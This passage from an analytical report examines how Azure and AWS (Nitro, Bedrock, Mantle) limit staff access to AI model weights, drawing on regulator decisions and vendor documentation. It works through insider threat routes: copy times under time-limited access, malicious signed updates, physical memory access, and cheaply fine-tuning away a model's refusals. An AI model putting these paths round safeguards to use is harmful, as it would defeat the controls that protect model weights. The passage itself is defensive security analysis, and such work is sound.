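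An Amazon engineer who adds Claude to a shopping app in this way sends prompts and gets answers back, much as an outside customer does. The licence, as Amazon described it, does not require anyone to give her the weights. Bedrock's operators have technical access because they run the service. The CMA did not describe any duty on Anthropic like OpenAI's duty to disclose, although the deleted passages could contain one.

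Amazon also had a right to consult with and advise Anthropic's management on significant business issues, and to raise concerns about them. Anthropic had to notify Amazon of a potential change of control, so that Amazon could make a counteroffer within a set time. The full decision leaves the description of this notification requirement blank, but the CMA's *Summary of phase 1 decision* includes it.

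The CMA never decided whether all this amounted to material influence. Anthropic's UK turnover did not exceed £70 million, and the CMA found no basis for concluding that the two companies together supplied 25 percent of any UK market. The deal was therefore too small to fall within its powers, and that finding doesn't show how much Amazon could learn or influence.

The CMA also reviewed Google's investment in Anthropic, and published its full decision in December 2024, after closing the case (*Alphabet Inc. (Google LLC) / Anthropic merger inquiry*, 2024). In the FTC study, staff cited press reports that Google had invested about $2.55 billion in non-voting shares and that Anthropic had committed to spend $3 billion or more on Google's cloud. Staff did not name Google as having any consultation rights, employee exchanges or access to IP. Anthropic signed separate contracts with Google and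 Amazon, so Google's terms can't be inferred from Amazon's.

The next table separates the terms that the regulators attached to a named partnership from those that the FTC left anonymous.

| Term | Named partnership | Anonymous FTC finding |
|---|---|---|
| Licence or access to models and other IP | Microsoft–OpenAI; Amazon–Anthropic | Multiple partnerships |
| Duty to disclose technology or information | Microsoft–OpenAI, contents deleted | None stated in these terms |
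| Right to consult or advise | Amazon–Anthropic | At least one partnership |
| Advance notice of decisions | Amazon–Anthropic, for a change of control | At least one partnership |
| Exchange of employees | None | At least one partnership |
| Customer counts and revenue trends | None | At least one host |
| Plan to train on a partner's outputs | None | At least one host |
| New models on the host's cloud without delay | None | At least one partnership |
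| Joint chip design | Microsoft–OpenAI; Amazon–Anthropic | Multiple hosts |

Even where both columns have an entry, the named partnership may not be the anonymous one. For example, Amazon had a right to consult Anthropic, but the FTC may have been describing another host with the same kind of right.

### Amazon and Anthropic since 2024

In November 2024, two months after the CMA's decision, Amazon invested another $4 billion in Anthropic, bringing its total to $8 billion. In April 2026 Anthropic committed to spending over $100 billion on AWS. The minimum spending commitment in the FTC study was $4 billion, a figure taken from press reports that predate the second investment.

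The CMA has reasoned that a computing contract can give a host material influence over a developer that comes to depend on it. A commitment of this size could create such dependence, though Anthropic also gains bargaining power as a very large customer. If Anthropic trains and runs more of its models on AWS, more copies of the weights will probably sit on machines that Amazon's employees maintain, although the commitment does not change who may open them.

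Amazon's and Anthropic's interests can still diverge. In June 2026 Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, reportedly warned officials about Claude Fable 5, an Anthropic model, after Amazon researchers had tested it. Amazon earns money when customers use Claude on Bedrock and gains when Anthropic's value rises, so it had commercial reasons to keep quiet. It also develops competing models, so a sceptic could question its motives, although a competitive motive doesn't rule out a genuine safety concern.

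The reports describe people using the model. Researchers can test a model by sending it prompts and reading the answers, as a customer does, so the episode is not evidence that anyone at Amazon opened or copied the weights. The terms the CMA described allowed Amazon to raise concerns with Anthropic directly, but the published wording did not require Amazon to go to Anthropic first or to keep its concerns between the two companies.

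## How Azure limits its own staff

The regulators' published accounts do not describe any security terms in the contracts, so most of what outsiders know about how Azure limits its staff comes from Microsoft's customer documentation. That documentation is mostly about the data customers send to Azure. A control that keeps engineers away from this data protects a model's weights only if it also covers the machines and files that hold the weights.

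### Who may read customers' traffic

Microsoft says it hosts its AI platforms, including the Azure service that sells OpenAI's models, entirely on its own servers, with no connection to the model's supplier while the model runs. This keeps customers' data away from OpenAI, but it also prevents OpenAI from using the service to monitor what Microsoft does with the weights. OpenAI may get reports some other way, but Microsoft's documentation does not mention any.

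Microsoft says that when Azure's abuse monitoring finds signs of misuse, it may select a sample of the customer's prompts and outputs for review. By default an AI model reviews the sample, and employees look at it if necessary. Employees need a team manager's approval for temporary access, work from secured computers, and look up individual requests by their identifiers, so they presumably cannot browse everything a customer has sent. They confirm or correct the system's judgment under written guidelines. For models deployed in the European Economic Area, these employees are located there too.

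Microsoft keeps text awaiting human review in a separate store in each geography, and software separates each customer's text from that of other customers. A customer can apply for "modified abuse monitoring", which ends both the storage and the human review. Once Microsoft approves, the customer can check a setting called ContentLogging, which reads "false" when storage is off. Microsoft's own system supplies this value, so the customer still has to trust that it matches what the service does. Automated checks may continue, and if they find signs of severe or repeated abuse, Microsoft may limit the customer's access or ask it to accept human review again.

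In the same documentation, Microsoft comes closest to discussing weights when it describes models that customers fine-tune with their own data. It reserves each fine-tuned model for the customer that made it and encrypts the model at rest "when not deployed for inferencing". The qualification makes sense because chips calculate on unencrypted weights. Microsoft makes no similar statement there about OpenAI's original models.

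### The general rules for Azure engineers

According to Microsoft's account of operator access, data-centre technicians may handle storage devices, but Microsoft encrypts all the data on them and does not give technicians the keys. It also encrypts network traffic, "with some exceptions" that it does not list. Most work on Azure's software is automated, and engineers step in for preventive maintenance, faults that the monitoring systems find, and some customer complaints.

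By default, Microsoft's engineers have "zero standing access" (no permanent permission) to customer content and no privileged access to the live systems that serve customers. An engineer who needs more access has to request a temporary role, which covers only the operations the job requires and expires after a set time. Microsoft logs the requests and approvals and monitors them for anomalies.

Microsoft counts prompts and outputs as customer content, so the ban on standing access covers the hospital's letters. Microsoft has not said that OpenAI's weights count as customer content, and the term would fit them poorly, since no Azure customer put them on Azure. The rule about production systems is more useful for protecting weights, because the working copies are on production machines, and an engineer without privileged access to those machines presumably can't open them.

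Zero standing access is a weaker claim than Bedrock's zero operator access because an engineer can get access once the system or a manager approves. Microsoft says that how much the engineer can then reach "depends on the service, workload architecture, and configuration", but does not specify this for the service that runs OpenAI's models.

Microsoft requires everyone who operates Azure's infrastructure to use a secure access workstation, a specially hardened computer, and operators sign in to it with an administrative account separate from their ordinary one. These workstations mainly defend against outsiders who try to trick an employee or steal a password. They do less against a dishonest employee, who is authorised to use one, although the logs may record what he does there.

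The time limit also does little to prevent copying. At 10 gigabits a second, a modest speed for a data-centre network, a 400-gigabyte model takes a little over five minutes to copy. An engineer approved for an hour could copy it if his role let him read the file and the network let him send it somewhere. The scope of the role therefore matters much more than its duration. Microsoft has not published which roles, if any, can read OpenAI's weights.

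Microsoft says that it and third parties regularly audit access to customer data, partly by sampling, to confirm the access was appropriate. It does not say whether the audits also cover access to models.

### One maintenance request from start to finish

Suppose the hospital's letter-writing tool starts returning errors that its staff can't fix, so they open a support ticket with Azure. Microsoft describes what happens next.

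1. A support engineer reads the ticket and tries standard tools and the data that the service generates about itself.
2. If that fails, she or a colleague on a more specialised team asks for higher permissions.
3. An automated system considers how much of the hospital's setup the request covers, what level of permission it involves, and how the engineer has proved her identity. Some requests also need the approval of a Microsoft manager.
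4. If she needs to see the hospital's data, and the hospital has switched on a feature called Customer Lockbox, the hospital must agree as well. Microsoft emails the hospital's designated approver, who can read the original ticket before deciding.
5. If the approver refuses, or doesn't answer within four days, the engineer gets no access. If the approver agrees, she gets access for the period stated in the request.
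6. The system revokes her access automatically when the period ends, according to Microsoft's *Identity and access management overview*, and the hospital can read the record of the request and the decision.

Customer Lockbox gives customers a veto over Microsoft's access to their data, but it is off by default. *Azure Lockbox Helps Customers Control Data Access by Microsoft* (Miller, 2026) notes that the feature is free but requires an applicable Azure support plan, which could exclude organisations that buy their support from another company. Miller advises customers to manage their own encryption keys first and to treat Lockbox as an addition.

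Microsoft says its engineers can act without the customer's approval in an emergency, such as a major outage or a security or abuse incident. It says emergencies are rare and mostly don't require access to customer data. Lockbox also doesn't apply when a government or court demands the data, or when exposure is accidental, as when a network engineer records traffic to find a fault and captures some customer data.

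The hospital's problem could instead lie in the model. Suppose a server keeps failing as it loads the weights, and Microsoft's monitoring detects this before any customer complains. Microsoft has not described a repair of this kind, but its general rules suggest that an engineer would request temporary privileged access to the server, possibly needing a manager's approval, and then replace the damaged file. The engineer would not need to see any letters, so the hospital would not receive a Lockbox request.

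OpenAI would not receive a Lockbox request either, because the customer using the Azure service approves these requests and OpenAI is the model's supplier. OpenAI's contract may entitle it to approve such repairs or at least be told about them, but neither company has announced that right.

OpenAI is in a better position when it rents Azure machines for its own work, such as training. It is then an ordinary customer, and weights in its own storage would presumably count as customer data. Lockbox covers Azure's storage and virtual machines, so OpenAI could refuse an engineer's request for access, subject to the same exceptions. It is not public whether OpenAI has turned Lockbox on.

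### Which controls reach the weights

The table applies the published controls to the service that sells OpenAI's models to Azure customers.

| Control | Customer's data, including traffic | Weights of OpenAI's models |
|---|---|---|
| No live connection to OpenAI | Protected from OpenAI's staff | No effect on Microsoft's staff |
| No standing access to customer content | Protected | Apparently not covered |
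| No privileged production access by default | Protected | Probably protected |
| Temporary, approved access | Protected | Probably protected, with Microsoft as the only approver |
| Secured workstations and logs | Protected | Probably protected |
| Encrypted storage | Protected | Protected on disk |
| Customer-managed keys | Protected where the customer sets them up | Not covered |
| Customer Lockbox | Protected if switched on, with exceptions | Not covered |

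"Probably" in the last column marks an inference. Microsoft describes these as rules for Azure as a whole, and the weights are on Azure machines, but a particular service could have stricter rules, or exceptions that Microsoft has not published. Only two of the controls, Lockbox and customer-managed keys, let someone outside Microsoft refuse access. The customer holds both, and they protect only the customer's data.

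### What Microsoft says about weights

Microsoft's most direct statements about weights are in its *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026), a policy on dangerous capabilities in its most advanced models. If a model poses a high risk in an area such as biological weapons or cyberattacks, Microsoft says it will apply security "protective against most cybercrime groups and insider threats", so it does treat its own staff as a possible threat to weights. Its examples of such security include encrypting the weights, restricting access to its most capable models' weights to core research, safety and security teams, and having testers imitate people trying to steal weights.

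For models that pose a critical risk, Microsoft says it will probably need tamper-resistant workstations and physical limits on the bandwidth between the machines that hold weights and the outside world. A bandwidth limit, unlike a time limit on access, would slow copying. At one megabit a second, the 400-gigabyte model that took five minutes to copy would take more than a month. Answers to customers are mostly short pieces of text, so a cap could slow a thief much more than it slows customers, although a busy service would need a higher one. Microsoft says these practices still need work.

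The list of teams with access to weights leaves out the engineers who run the serving software. If Microsoft applied the rule strictly to a model on Azure, those engineers would have to run the service without being able to read the weights. Microsoft doesn't explain how they would do this, and it may have meant the rule to cover only the stored master copies.

It is also doubtful that the rule applies to OpenAI's models. Microsoft writes that the framework governs "first party frontier model development at Microsoft", meaning its own models, and does not mention OpenAI. The framework does cover another company's model if Microsoft fine-tunes it with more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. Where Microsoft doesn't know the original figure, it uses a third of 10^25 calculations, or about 3.3 × 10^24. Training a model to stop refusing certain requests takes a tiny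 fraction of that, so a Microsoft team could do this to an OpenAI model without coming near the threshold.

Microsoft does not claim that its operators have no access to OpenAI's weights, whether in its documentation for the OpenAI service, its account of operator access or the framework. By contrast, AWS says that its operators cannot sign in to the machines beneath Bedrock's serving system or reach customer data there. Azure's confidential inferencing is a separate service and does not change what Microsoft says about the ordinary one. Microsoft may have protections it does not disclose, since a detailed description could help a thief, but outsiders have no published claim to test.

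### The "digital escorts" on Defense Department systems

Microsoft describes in some detail how engineers get access, but says less about who the engineers are. In July 2025 ProPublica, a nonprofit news organisation, reported that Microsoft had for nearly a decade used engineers in China to help maintain the US Defense Department's cloud systems. The department requires people who handle sensitive data to be US citizens, nationals or permanent residents. Microsoft therefore paired its foreign engineers with "digital escorts", Americans who held security clearances.

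An engineer in China would file an online ticket to take on a job, and an escort in the United States would pick it up. The two met on a video call. The engineer briefly described the task, perhaps a firewall update, and sent the commands. The escort pasted them into the government's system, where they ran without the engineer needing a login.

The escorts often could not judge the commands. Insight Global, a staffing company that supplied them, advertised an escort job starting at $18 an hour. The main requirement was a "secret" clearance, and technical skills were only preferred. One of its escorts, on a team of about 50 that handled hundreds of these exchanges a month, told ProPublica, "We're trusting that what they're doing isn't malicious, but we really can't tell." Matthew Erickson, a former Microsoft engineer who worked on the system, agreed that an escort would not recognise a harmful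 script with an innocent name. He thought such a script could do only limited damage, and said the arrangement at least provided a recording and a witness.

Microsoft replied that its global workers had no direct access to customer data or systems and that it trained the escorts. It also pointed to automated code reviews and an internal approval process called Lockbox, in which a Microsoft employee in the United States reviews the request. ProPublica did not report that any of the engineers had stolen data or sabotaged a system, and its investigation did not concern OpenAI's models or their weights.

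The dispute most relevant to other customers was about disclosure. Microsoft said it had described the escorts in its security documents, but former officials said they had never heard of them. ProPublica later obtained the 125-page plan that Microsoft submitted in February 2025. About two-thirds of the way through, Microsoft wrote that screened operators escorted "non-screened personnel", but it did not mention that those personnel could be foreigners working abroad or that the escorts could be contractors. The department's IT agency accepted the plan.

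Microsoft had also hired an outside assessor, Kratos, as the government's process allows. Microsoft said it had demonstrated the escort system to Kratos but not directly to federal officials. Kratos did not say whether its assessors knew that unscreened staff could be foreign, and it denied a former Microsoft employee's suggestion that Microsoft was paying for the result it wanted. Although the Defense Department had citizenship rules, a right to review security plans and an assessor's report, its senior officials did not know who was maintaining its systems. An ordinary Azure customer usually has far fewer ways to check. OpenAI may have negotiated for more, but neither OpenAI nor Microsoft has published what it knows about the staff who maintain the servers that hold OpenAI's weights.

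Microsoft changed its practice within days, saying on 18 July 2025 that no China-based engineering teams would provide technical assistance for the Defense Department's cloud. It then suggested that it would do the same for a separate government cloud used by parts of the Justice, Treasury and Commerce departments. It confirmed to ProPublica that it had used a similar arrangement there. Amazon said it did not use personnel in China to support federal contracts, and Google said its government business had no digital escort programme. Both companies were describing government work, so their answers don't show who maintains their commercial clouds.

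In August Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced a letter of concern to Microsoft, an investigation into whether the China-based engineers had compromised security, and a new third-party audit. New department rules in September allowed only personnel from "non-adversarial countries" and required escorts to be technically qualified in the systems they supervise. Cloud companies must also log who the escort and the engineer were, their countries of origin and the commands they ran. ProPublica's *Trump Signs Defense Bill Prohibiting China-Based Engineers in Pentagon IT Work* reports that in December Congress's annual defence law required Hegseth to bar people from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea from direct or indirect access to the department's cloud systems. The Pentagon did not respond when ProPublica asked how the investigation and audit were going.

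These rules apply to the Defense Department's systems, so they don't cover the commercial Azure service that runs OpenAI's models. In its documentation for that service, Microsoft promises that abuse reviewers for European deployments work in Europe, but it makes no promise about where any other staff work, including the engineers who maintain the servers.

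## Amazon's claim that its staff cannot enter Nitro servers

On Azure, an engineer can enter a production system once a temporary role is approved. AWS says it built its own servers without any way for operators to get in, so there is no access to approve. This claim depends on the Nitro System, the hardware and software beneath Elastic Compute Cloud (EC2), the AWS server rental service. EC2 customers usually rent an instance, which is a virtual machine on one of those servers. AWS (2024) describes the design in a public paper and states that all EC2 instances launched since the beginning of 2018 run on Nitro.

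### How Nitro closes the routes to a customer's memory

Before Nitro, the software that managed an EC2 server, called Dom0, ran on the same kind of general-purpose processor as customers' programs. An administrator who can log in to Dom0 can typically read the memory of every virtual machine on the server. According to AWS's *The Nitro System journey*, AWS broke Dom0 up in stages and replaced every component.

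Most of the functions moved to Nitro Cards, small computers with their own chips and firmware that sit in the same case as the server's main board. AWS's *The components of the Nitro System* describes how the cards handle networking, storage and the commands that start and stop virtual machines. Engineers who maintain those functions therefore no longer have software running beside the customer's. The cards also encrypt storage and network traffic, and AWS says that the keys exist in readable form only in the cards' protected memory. This prevents staff from reading data on removed drives, and also data in recorded traffic between two instances if the servers at both ends have recent enough cards.

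The Nitro Security Chip blocks attacks through a server's firmware, which could otherwise let someone take control of the machine before its other protections had started. When a Nitro server starts up, its main card, the Nitro Controller, first checks its own software. If the check finds a change, the server can't decrypt the data it needs to continue, and AWS takes it out of service. The security chip holds the main processors in reset until the Controller has also checked the main board's firmware. Once the server is running, the chip intercepts attempts to rewrite firmware, including attempts by a customer who has rented the whole machine and could otherwise leave a hidden program behind to spy on the next customer.

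The Nitro hypervisor still divides up the server's memory and assigns graphics processors (GPUs) and other AI chips to virtual machines. Its code therefore controls the memory that holds the weights, but AWS has removed the usual ways for a person to use that control. The hypervisor has no login and no shell, the program in which an administrator types commands. It also has no networking software or general-purpose file system, so an intruder who found a bug in it would have few tools and no direct connection to the network.

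This leaves operators with a limited set of management commands. The system checks who is sending each command and logs it, and AWS says that none of the commands let any operator, however senior, access customer data. According to AWS's *Passive communications design*, the hypervisor and the Controller only wait for commands and return results, so AWS can treat any attempt by either to open a connection as a sign of a bug or a break-in.

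Because of this design, AWS engineers sometimes can't find the cause of a subtle server fault on the spot, and have to work with the customer to reproduce it on separate hardware that isn't serving customers. A company that had kept private access for its engineers would have less need to do this, although AWS is the only source for the practice.

### The claim about AI chips and the contract

In April 2024 AWS extended the claim to servers that run AI. AWSInsider (2024), a trade news site, quoted the company as saying there was "no mechanism for any Amazon employee to access a Nitro EC2 instance" that customers use, or to access data that customers send to a GPU or other AI chip. AWS listed instances with its own Inferentia and Trainium chips and several with GPUs. The extension matters for model weights because a large model that is answering prompts keeps most of its weights in the AI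 chips' own memory. The phrase "any Amazon employee" is broader than "operator" because it includes executives and the researchers who build Amazon's own models.

AWS has since mentioned weights explicitly. *Overview of the AWS Nitro System* (Wilson, 2026), a set of conference slides by an AWS vice president, lists the need to run models without exposing inputs or weights to operators as one of the challenges of AI. AWS also says that the protection is always on and requires no changes to customers' code.

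The promise is also part of the contract. AWS added a clause on Nitro to its Service Terms, which set conditions for particular services, and announced it in a statement reposted by Global Security Mag, a security trade publication (Global Security Mag's *Delivering on the AWS Digital Sovereignty Pledge*). The clause says that AWS personnel have no access to "Your Content" on Nitro instances and no technical means of reading or copying it. If this proved false, a customer could presumably sue AWS for breach of contract. But the customer would first have to find out, and AWS keeps the logs of what its operators do.

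### What outsiders have checked

One outside firm has published a review of the claim. According to *Public Report* (Redford, 2023), AWS engaged NCC Group, a cybersecurity company, in the last quarter of 2022 to review Nitro's architecture, focusing on specific claims about the security of its APIs, which receive management commands. The report itself, by Redford and Kuan, is 11 pages long and dates the work to the first quarter of 2023. Its description of Nitro comes from public documents, although the reviewers may have seen more than they described.

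AWS says NCC Group affirmed several claims, including that AWS employees have no mechanism for logging in to the underlying server and that no management API can access customer content there. NCC Group found that, "as a matter of design", Nitro had "no gaps" that would undermine the claims.

The words "as a matter of design" limit the finding a good deal. An architecture review assesses whether a system would have the claimed properties if built as described, and doesn't involve searching the servers in AWS's data centres for a leftover login. AWS also paid for the review and made the claims under examination. This is normal in the security business, and NCC Group had a reputation to protect, but it means that nobody independent of AWS set the scope. Because the work focused on APIs, it is also weak evidence about technicians with physical access to the servers or about services that AWS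 builds on top of them.

AWS now describes the review more broadly. Wilson's slides say that NCC Group "affirmed all Nitro System security claims". The slides cite no later outside review, although AWS has changed Nitro considerably since 2023.

The largest change is a mathematical proof about part of the hypervisor. In June 2026 AWS released the Nitro Isolation Engine, a small component that controls all access to virtual machines' memory. According to Saidi, in *AWS Nitro Isolation Engine*, the rest of the hypervisor can reach customers' data only through this component. AWS's engineers used formal verification, which shows that a property holds for every possible input and state, whereas a test covers only the cases tried. They proved, among other things, that no unauthorised party can read or alter a virtual machine's private data. The models and proofs run to around 260,000 lines according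 to AWS's 2025 announcement, *Nitro Isolation Engine*, and 330,000 according to Wilson's slides. A program called Isabelle/HOL checks the proofs.

If the proof holds, a dishonest AWS engineer who slipped malicious code into another part of the hypervisor could not use that code to read a model's weights from the server's memory. But the proof has several limits.

- It covers only the commands for starting, running and shutting down a virtual machine.
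- It assumes that the hardware works correctly, and so does the compiler, the program that turns the engineers' code into instructions for the processor.
- AWS offers the engine only on servers with Graviton5, its newest general-purpose processor. Frontier models run on GPUs or on chips such as Trainium, so the engine can protect their weights only if the server's main processor is also a Graviton5.
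- AWS did the proving itself. It plans to let third parties inspect the source code and the proofs, which would let them check the mathematics without taking AWS's word for it.

AWS says the work makes Nitro the first formally verified cloud hypervisor, but AWS verified only one component of the hypervisor. Outsiders who checked the proof would also need attestation to confirm that a particular server was running the proven code.

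In December 2026, AWS announced Nitro v7, a new generation of cards. The news reports are about speed and don't describe a new promise about operator access. PCQuest's *AWS re:Invent 2026* gives a maximum of 1.6 terabits a second per card. Hardwareluxx's German report *Trainium3SR und Trainium4* puts that at four times the previous generation's bandwidth. At the maximum rate, one card could move a 400-gigabyte model in two seconds. If AWS wanted to slow a thief by capping bandwidth, as Microsoft has proposed for its most dangerous models, the cap would have to be far below what the hardware allows.

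### The people who write Nitro's updates

AWS operators have nothing to log in to, but AWS writes Nitro's software and can replace it on a running server. The customer's virtual machines keep running during an update, and AWS says the effect on them is almost imperceptible. In principle, an update could add the login mechanism that AWS says does not exist, without the customer doing or noticing anything.

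AWS's *Change management for the Nitro System* describes the controls a dishonest engineer would have to get past. At least one colleague and an engineer with long experience of EC2 review every change. The code also goes through automated checks that AWS says nobody can bypass. The private key that signs finished software is available only to an automated system, which logs each signature. AWS then installs the update in waves and reverses it automatically if servers start to behave abnormally. AWS says the engineers who develop Nitro work in teams around the world, but doesn't name the countries.

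A single engineer would therefore have to recruit experienced reviewers or hide the malicious change from them, perhaps by disguising it as an honest bug. The gradual rollout would probably not catch a flaw that did nothing until he used it. He would also need a way to get the weights out, because the hypervisor has no network connection of its own. Theft by one person looks much harder on Nitro servers than on a system where an engineer can get temporary access to a server and copy a file.

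These controls are weaker against a decision by AWS itself, since the author, the reviewers and the people who maintain the signing system all work for the same managers. Anthropic would have to trust one of them to refuse. According to AWSInsider, AWS states on its Nitro product page that the security model eliminates "the possibility of human error and tampering". That claim is too strong, because people write the system and keep changing it.

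### Physical access and legal orders

Technicians still have to enter the buildings to repair servers. AWS's *Nitro System security in context* says that AWS admits only employees and contractors with a legitimate business need, and that they must pass two-factor authentication at least twice to reach the data-centre floor. AWS logs and audits its employees' entries, and escorts visitors. It also keeps control of storage devices that have held customer data until it has securely decommissioned them.

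Nitro's encrypted drives and firmware checks make it difficult for a technician to steal weights. But the lack of a login does not stop him from attaching a device to the memory of a running server. Some processors and AI chips encrypt their memory and others don't, so whether he could read the data depends on the hardware.

Governments can make demands of AWS as a company. An older version of its Customer Agreement, which another company filed with the US Securities and Exchange Commission, let AWS disclose a customer's content where the law or a binding government order required it. AWS promised to tell the customer about such an order unless doing so would break the law. If Nitro works as described, AWS could not comply by reading an instance's memory, but it could hand over anything it can read elsewhere. Nitro's design doesn't settle whether a court could make AWS write and sign a special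 update.

### A mistake in AWS's support permissions

AWS uses software permissions to control access to the many services that run on top of its servers. One is S3, its file storage service, an obvious place to keep a model's weights. In December 2021, AWS made a mistake in its support department's permissions.

Customers' AWS accounts include a role that AWS's support systems use to investigate problems. AWS writes the policy that defines what the role may do. According to AWS (2021), this policy mistakenly included S3:GetObject, a permission to read stored files, from 23:48 UTC on 21 December until 08:23 the next morning.

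Gupta (2021) wrote in *Data Breaches Love Holiday Seasons!* that the change gave AWS's support teams complete access to all customer data. AWS replied to such concerns that the permissions "were not and could not be used". It said that only a few tightly controlled support systems can take on the role, and that those systems have no function for opening stored files. Gupta was writing for Fortanix, which sells data protection, so he had a reason to emphasize the danger. He also treated permission as if it were the same as access. AWS's version is more plausible, since a permission is useless without a tool that can use it, but it depends on AWS's own account of what its support systems could do.

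Nobody has shown that any AWS employee read a file. But the episode shows that one line in a policy can change who can read stored data, whereas reading an instance's memory would require an engineer to alter Nitro's signed software. Outsiders could see this policy change because AWS publishes these policies. AWS said it was adding safeguards against a repeat.

### Whose staff Nitro keeps out

Nitro protects the customer renting a server against the company that owns it, so how well it protects Claude's weights depends on who the customer is.

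Suppose Anthropic rents a server with Trainium chips from AWS and loads a 400-gigabyte model onto it for further training. Anthropic owns the account, so it decides who can log in to the instance. If Nitro works as AWS says, an AWS hypervisor engineer cannot access the instance. An Anthropic researcher with a login could copy the weights, and preventing that is Anthropic's job. AWS's *Isolate data from your own operators* advises customers with very sensitive data to consider keeping their own staff out of the instance as well. AWS treats protection from the cloud operator and divisions within the customer's own workload as separate dimensions of security.

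If the same model runs on the same type of server for Bedrock, the account that serves it belongs to Amazon, which runs Bedrock. The hypervisor engineer still cannot access the instance, but the Bedrock team now decides who can log in. A Bedrock engineer with a login could copy the weights just as the Anthropic researcher could, and nothing in Nitro would stop her, because she works for the customer. EC2 also offers its customers, in this case Amazon, a console for fixing an instance whose network connection has failed.

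| Where the weights are | Whose account rents the server | Staff whom Nitro keeps out | Staff who could have a login |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's training servers on AWS | Anthropic | AWS's | Anthropic's |
| Claude Platform on AWS | Presumably Anthropic | AWS's | Anthropic's |
| Claude in Amazon Bedrock | Amazon | Those who operate EC2 | Bedrock's, unless Amazon locks them out |

On Bedrock, OpenAI's models are in the same position as Claude. The clause in the Service Terms doesn't fill the gap either, because it protects the content of the customer who rents the instance, and on Bedrock that customer would in effect be Amazon. Anthropic and OpenAI would have to rely on whatever their own agreements with Amazon provide about the weights.

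Amazon can lock out its own Bedrock staff, much as it advises customers to lock out theirs. It says it has done so in Mantle, the system that now serves models on Bedrock. NCC Group's review of Nitro, a separate system, is not evidence for that claim.

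## Claude on Amazon Bedrock

Nitro protects a server's renter from the people who run EC2, and on Bedrock, Amazon is the renter of the servers that run Claude. According to *Data protection*, a page of AWS's Bedrock user guide, AWS keeps a Model Deployment Account for each company whose models it sells, in every region where it offers Bedrock. The Bedrock team owns and operates these accounts, and the model makers, including Anthropic, have no access to them.

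### From Anthropic to Amazon's accounts

After Anthropic delivers a model, Bedrock makes what AWS calls a deep copy of Anthropic's inference and training software in those accounts. In programming, a deep copy is a complete duplicate rather than a pointer to the original. AWS mentions only software here, but inference software can't answer a prompt without weights, so the weights must go into the accounts too.

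Without access to the accounts, Anthropic can't delete Amazon's copies of the weights or switch them off. In June 2026, three days after Fable 5 and Mythos 5 went on sale, it had to ask AWS to revoke all users' access to both models, citing a US government export control directive, according to InfoQ's *Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock Requires Sharing Inference Data with Anthropic*. AWS later restored Fable 5. Revoking access stops customers from sending prompts but leaves the weights in Amazon's accounts, and only AWS could remove them.

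A single model can be in many of these accounts at once. AWS's *Claude Fable 5.1* lists six regions in the United States and Canada that may process a request sent through Bedrock's US routing option. A seventh, for US government customers, processes requests within the region. A region needs the weights to process a request, so Fable 5.1 is probably on machines in at least seven regions.

If stolen, these copies of Fable 5.1 may be as dangerous as copies of Mythos, which Anthropic offers only to vetted customers. AWS (2026) describes Mythos 5.1 as the same underlying model as Fable 5.1, with its full abilities in cybersecurity and biology. Fable 5.1 has classifiers that block requests in those areas. Such controls usually run in the serving software, and if these do, a copy of the weights would not include them. However, Anthropic may also have trained some restrictions into the model itself.

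### The older rules for AWS staff

AWS's *Exploring the zero operator access design of Mantle*, a December 2025 post about Bedrock's serving engine, also describes the general rules for AWS staff that Mantle tightened. Operators could access only the systems they needed for an assigned task, and only for as long as the task required. AWS logged and audited all access to systems that store or process customer data or metadata, and monitored it for anomalies. It also guarded against attempts to disable or bypass these controls.

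Under these rules, an engineer repairing a server that runs Claude might still have a legitimate reason to be on a machine with readable weights in its memory. Narrow permissions and the risk of detection would be the main things stopping her from copying them. Logs help AWS find a thief afterwards, but copying a model takes only minutes, so someone would have to respond to an alarm almost at once to stop the theft. Azure's temporary roles leave the same gap.

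The logging rule covers servers that answer prompts because they handle customer data. As written, it doesn't require AWS to log access to a storage system that holds only model files, including weights, because that system contains no customer data. AWS presumably logs that access too.

### How Mantle shuts operators out

With Mantle, AWS tried to remove operator access to customer data altogether. AWS says its zero operator access design "eliminates any technical means for AWS operators to access customer data". Anthony Liguori, Mantle's lead engineer, explained how the design works in AWS's December post.

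AWS gives Mantle none of the usual tools for working on a machine interactively. Mantle lacks Secure Shell, the standard program for logging in to a remote computer; Session Manager, AWS's equivalent; and serial consoles, the low-level connections engineers use when a machine's network has failed. A Bedrock engineer therefore presumably can't use EC2's repair console to reach a Mantle machine. Operators manage the service through automation and a set of APIs.

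All new inference software needs a signature, which AWS verifies before deployment, so an engineer can't simply install her own program on a server. AWS also describes the machines' configuration as immutable, meaning nobody can alter it in place.

The services that handle model weights and compute answers also use attestation, through the Nitro Trusted Platform Module. As a machine starts, the module records cryptographic fingerprints of the software that loads, and it can then sign a list of them. Any change to the software changes its fingerprint, so another system can reject a machine running unexpected software.

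Under the older rules, an engineer could request access to a server that was returning garbled text and log in to investigate. On Mantle, she presumably has to work from whatever error counts and status reports the server sends out, replace the machine, and try to reproduce the fault on a test system. If the bug is in the software, she writes a fix, and AWS signs it before it reaches any server. She never has a command line on a machine with Claude's weights in its memory.

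An AWS employee could still write a malicious Mantle update that AWS itself signs, and the same is true of Nitro. AWS has published who reviews changes to Nitro and how it protects the signing key, but Liguori says only that Mantle updates must be signed and verified.

Attestation solves this problem only if someone outside the Bedrock team checks the fingerprints. A malicious release that AWS had approved by mistake would have an approved fingerprint. Anthropic would be much better protected if it kept the list of acceptable fingerprints itself, but Liguori doesn't say who keeps it. He also cites no outside review of Mantle, although he promises customers more transparency and assurance about the design.

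### Whether the promise includes weights

Liguori always states the promise in terms of customer data, such as prompts and completions. He mentions weights once, when he explains which services use attestation.

Mantle's lack of logins probably also protects the weights in a server's memory, but weights exist outside the machines that answer prompts too. AWS has to move each new model from Anthropic's delivery into the deployment accounts, and it may keep spare copies. An API that copied Claude's weights from Virginia to Oregon would expose no customer's prompts, so it would be consistent with Liguori's promise. An operator with permission to use such an API might reach the weights without logging in to anything. AWS may have prevented this too, but Anthropic can't tell that from a promise about customer data.

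AWS made a more direct claim in mid-2026, when Amy Herzog, its chief information security officer, wrote in *Safely Releasing Frontier Models to Customers* that AWS had launched Mantle with "industry-leading privacy and protection for model weights". Herzog is responsible for AWS's security, so the claim is more than marketing, but it is half a sentence in a post about the return of Fable 5. She doesn't explain how the protection works or whom it keeps out, and customers, outside hackers and AWS's own engineers each require different measures. "Industry-leading" also only compares AWS with other hosts, which is a weaker claim than saying that no operator can read the weights.

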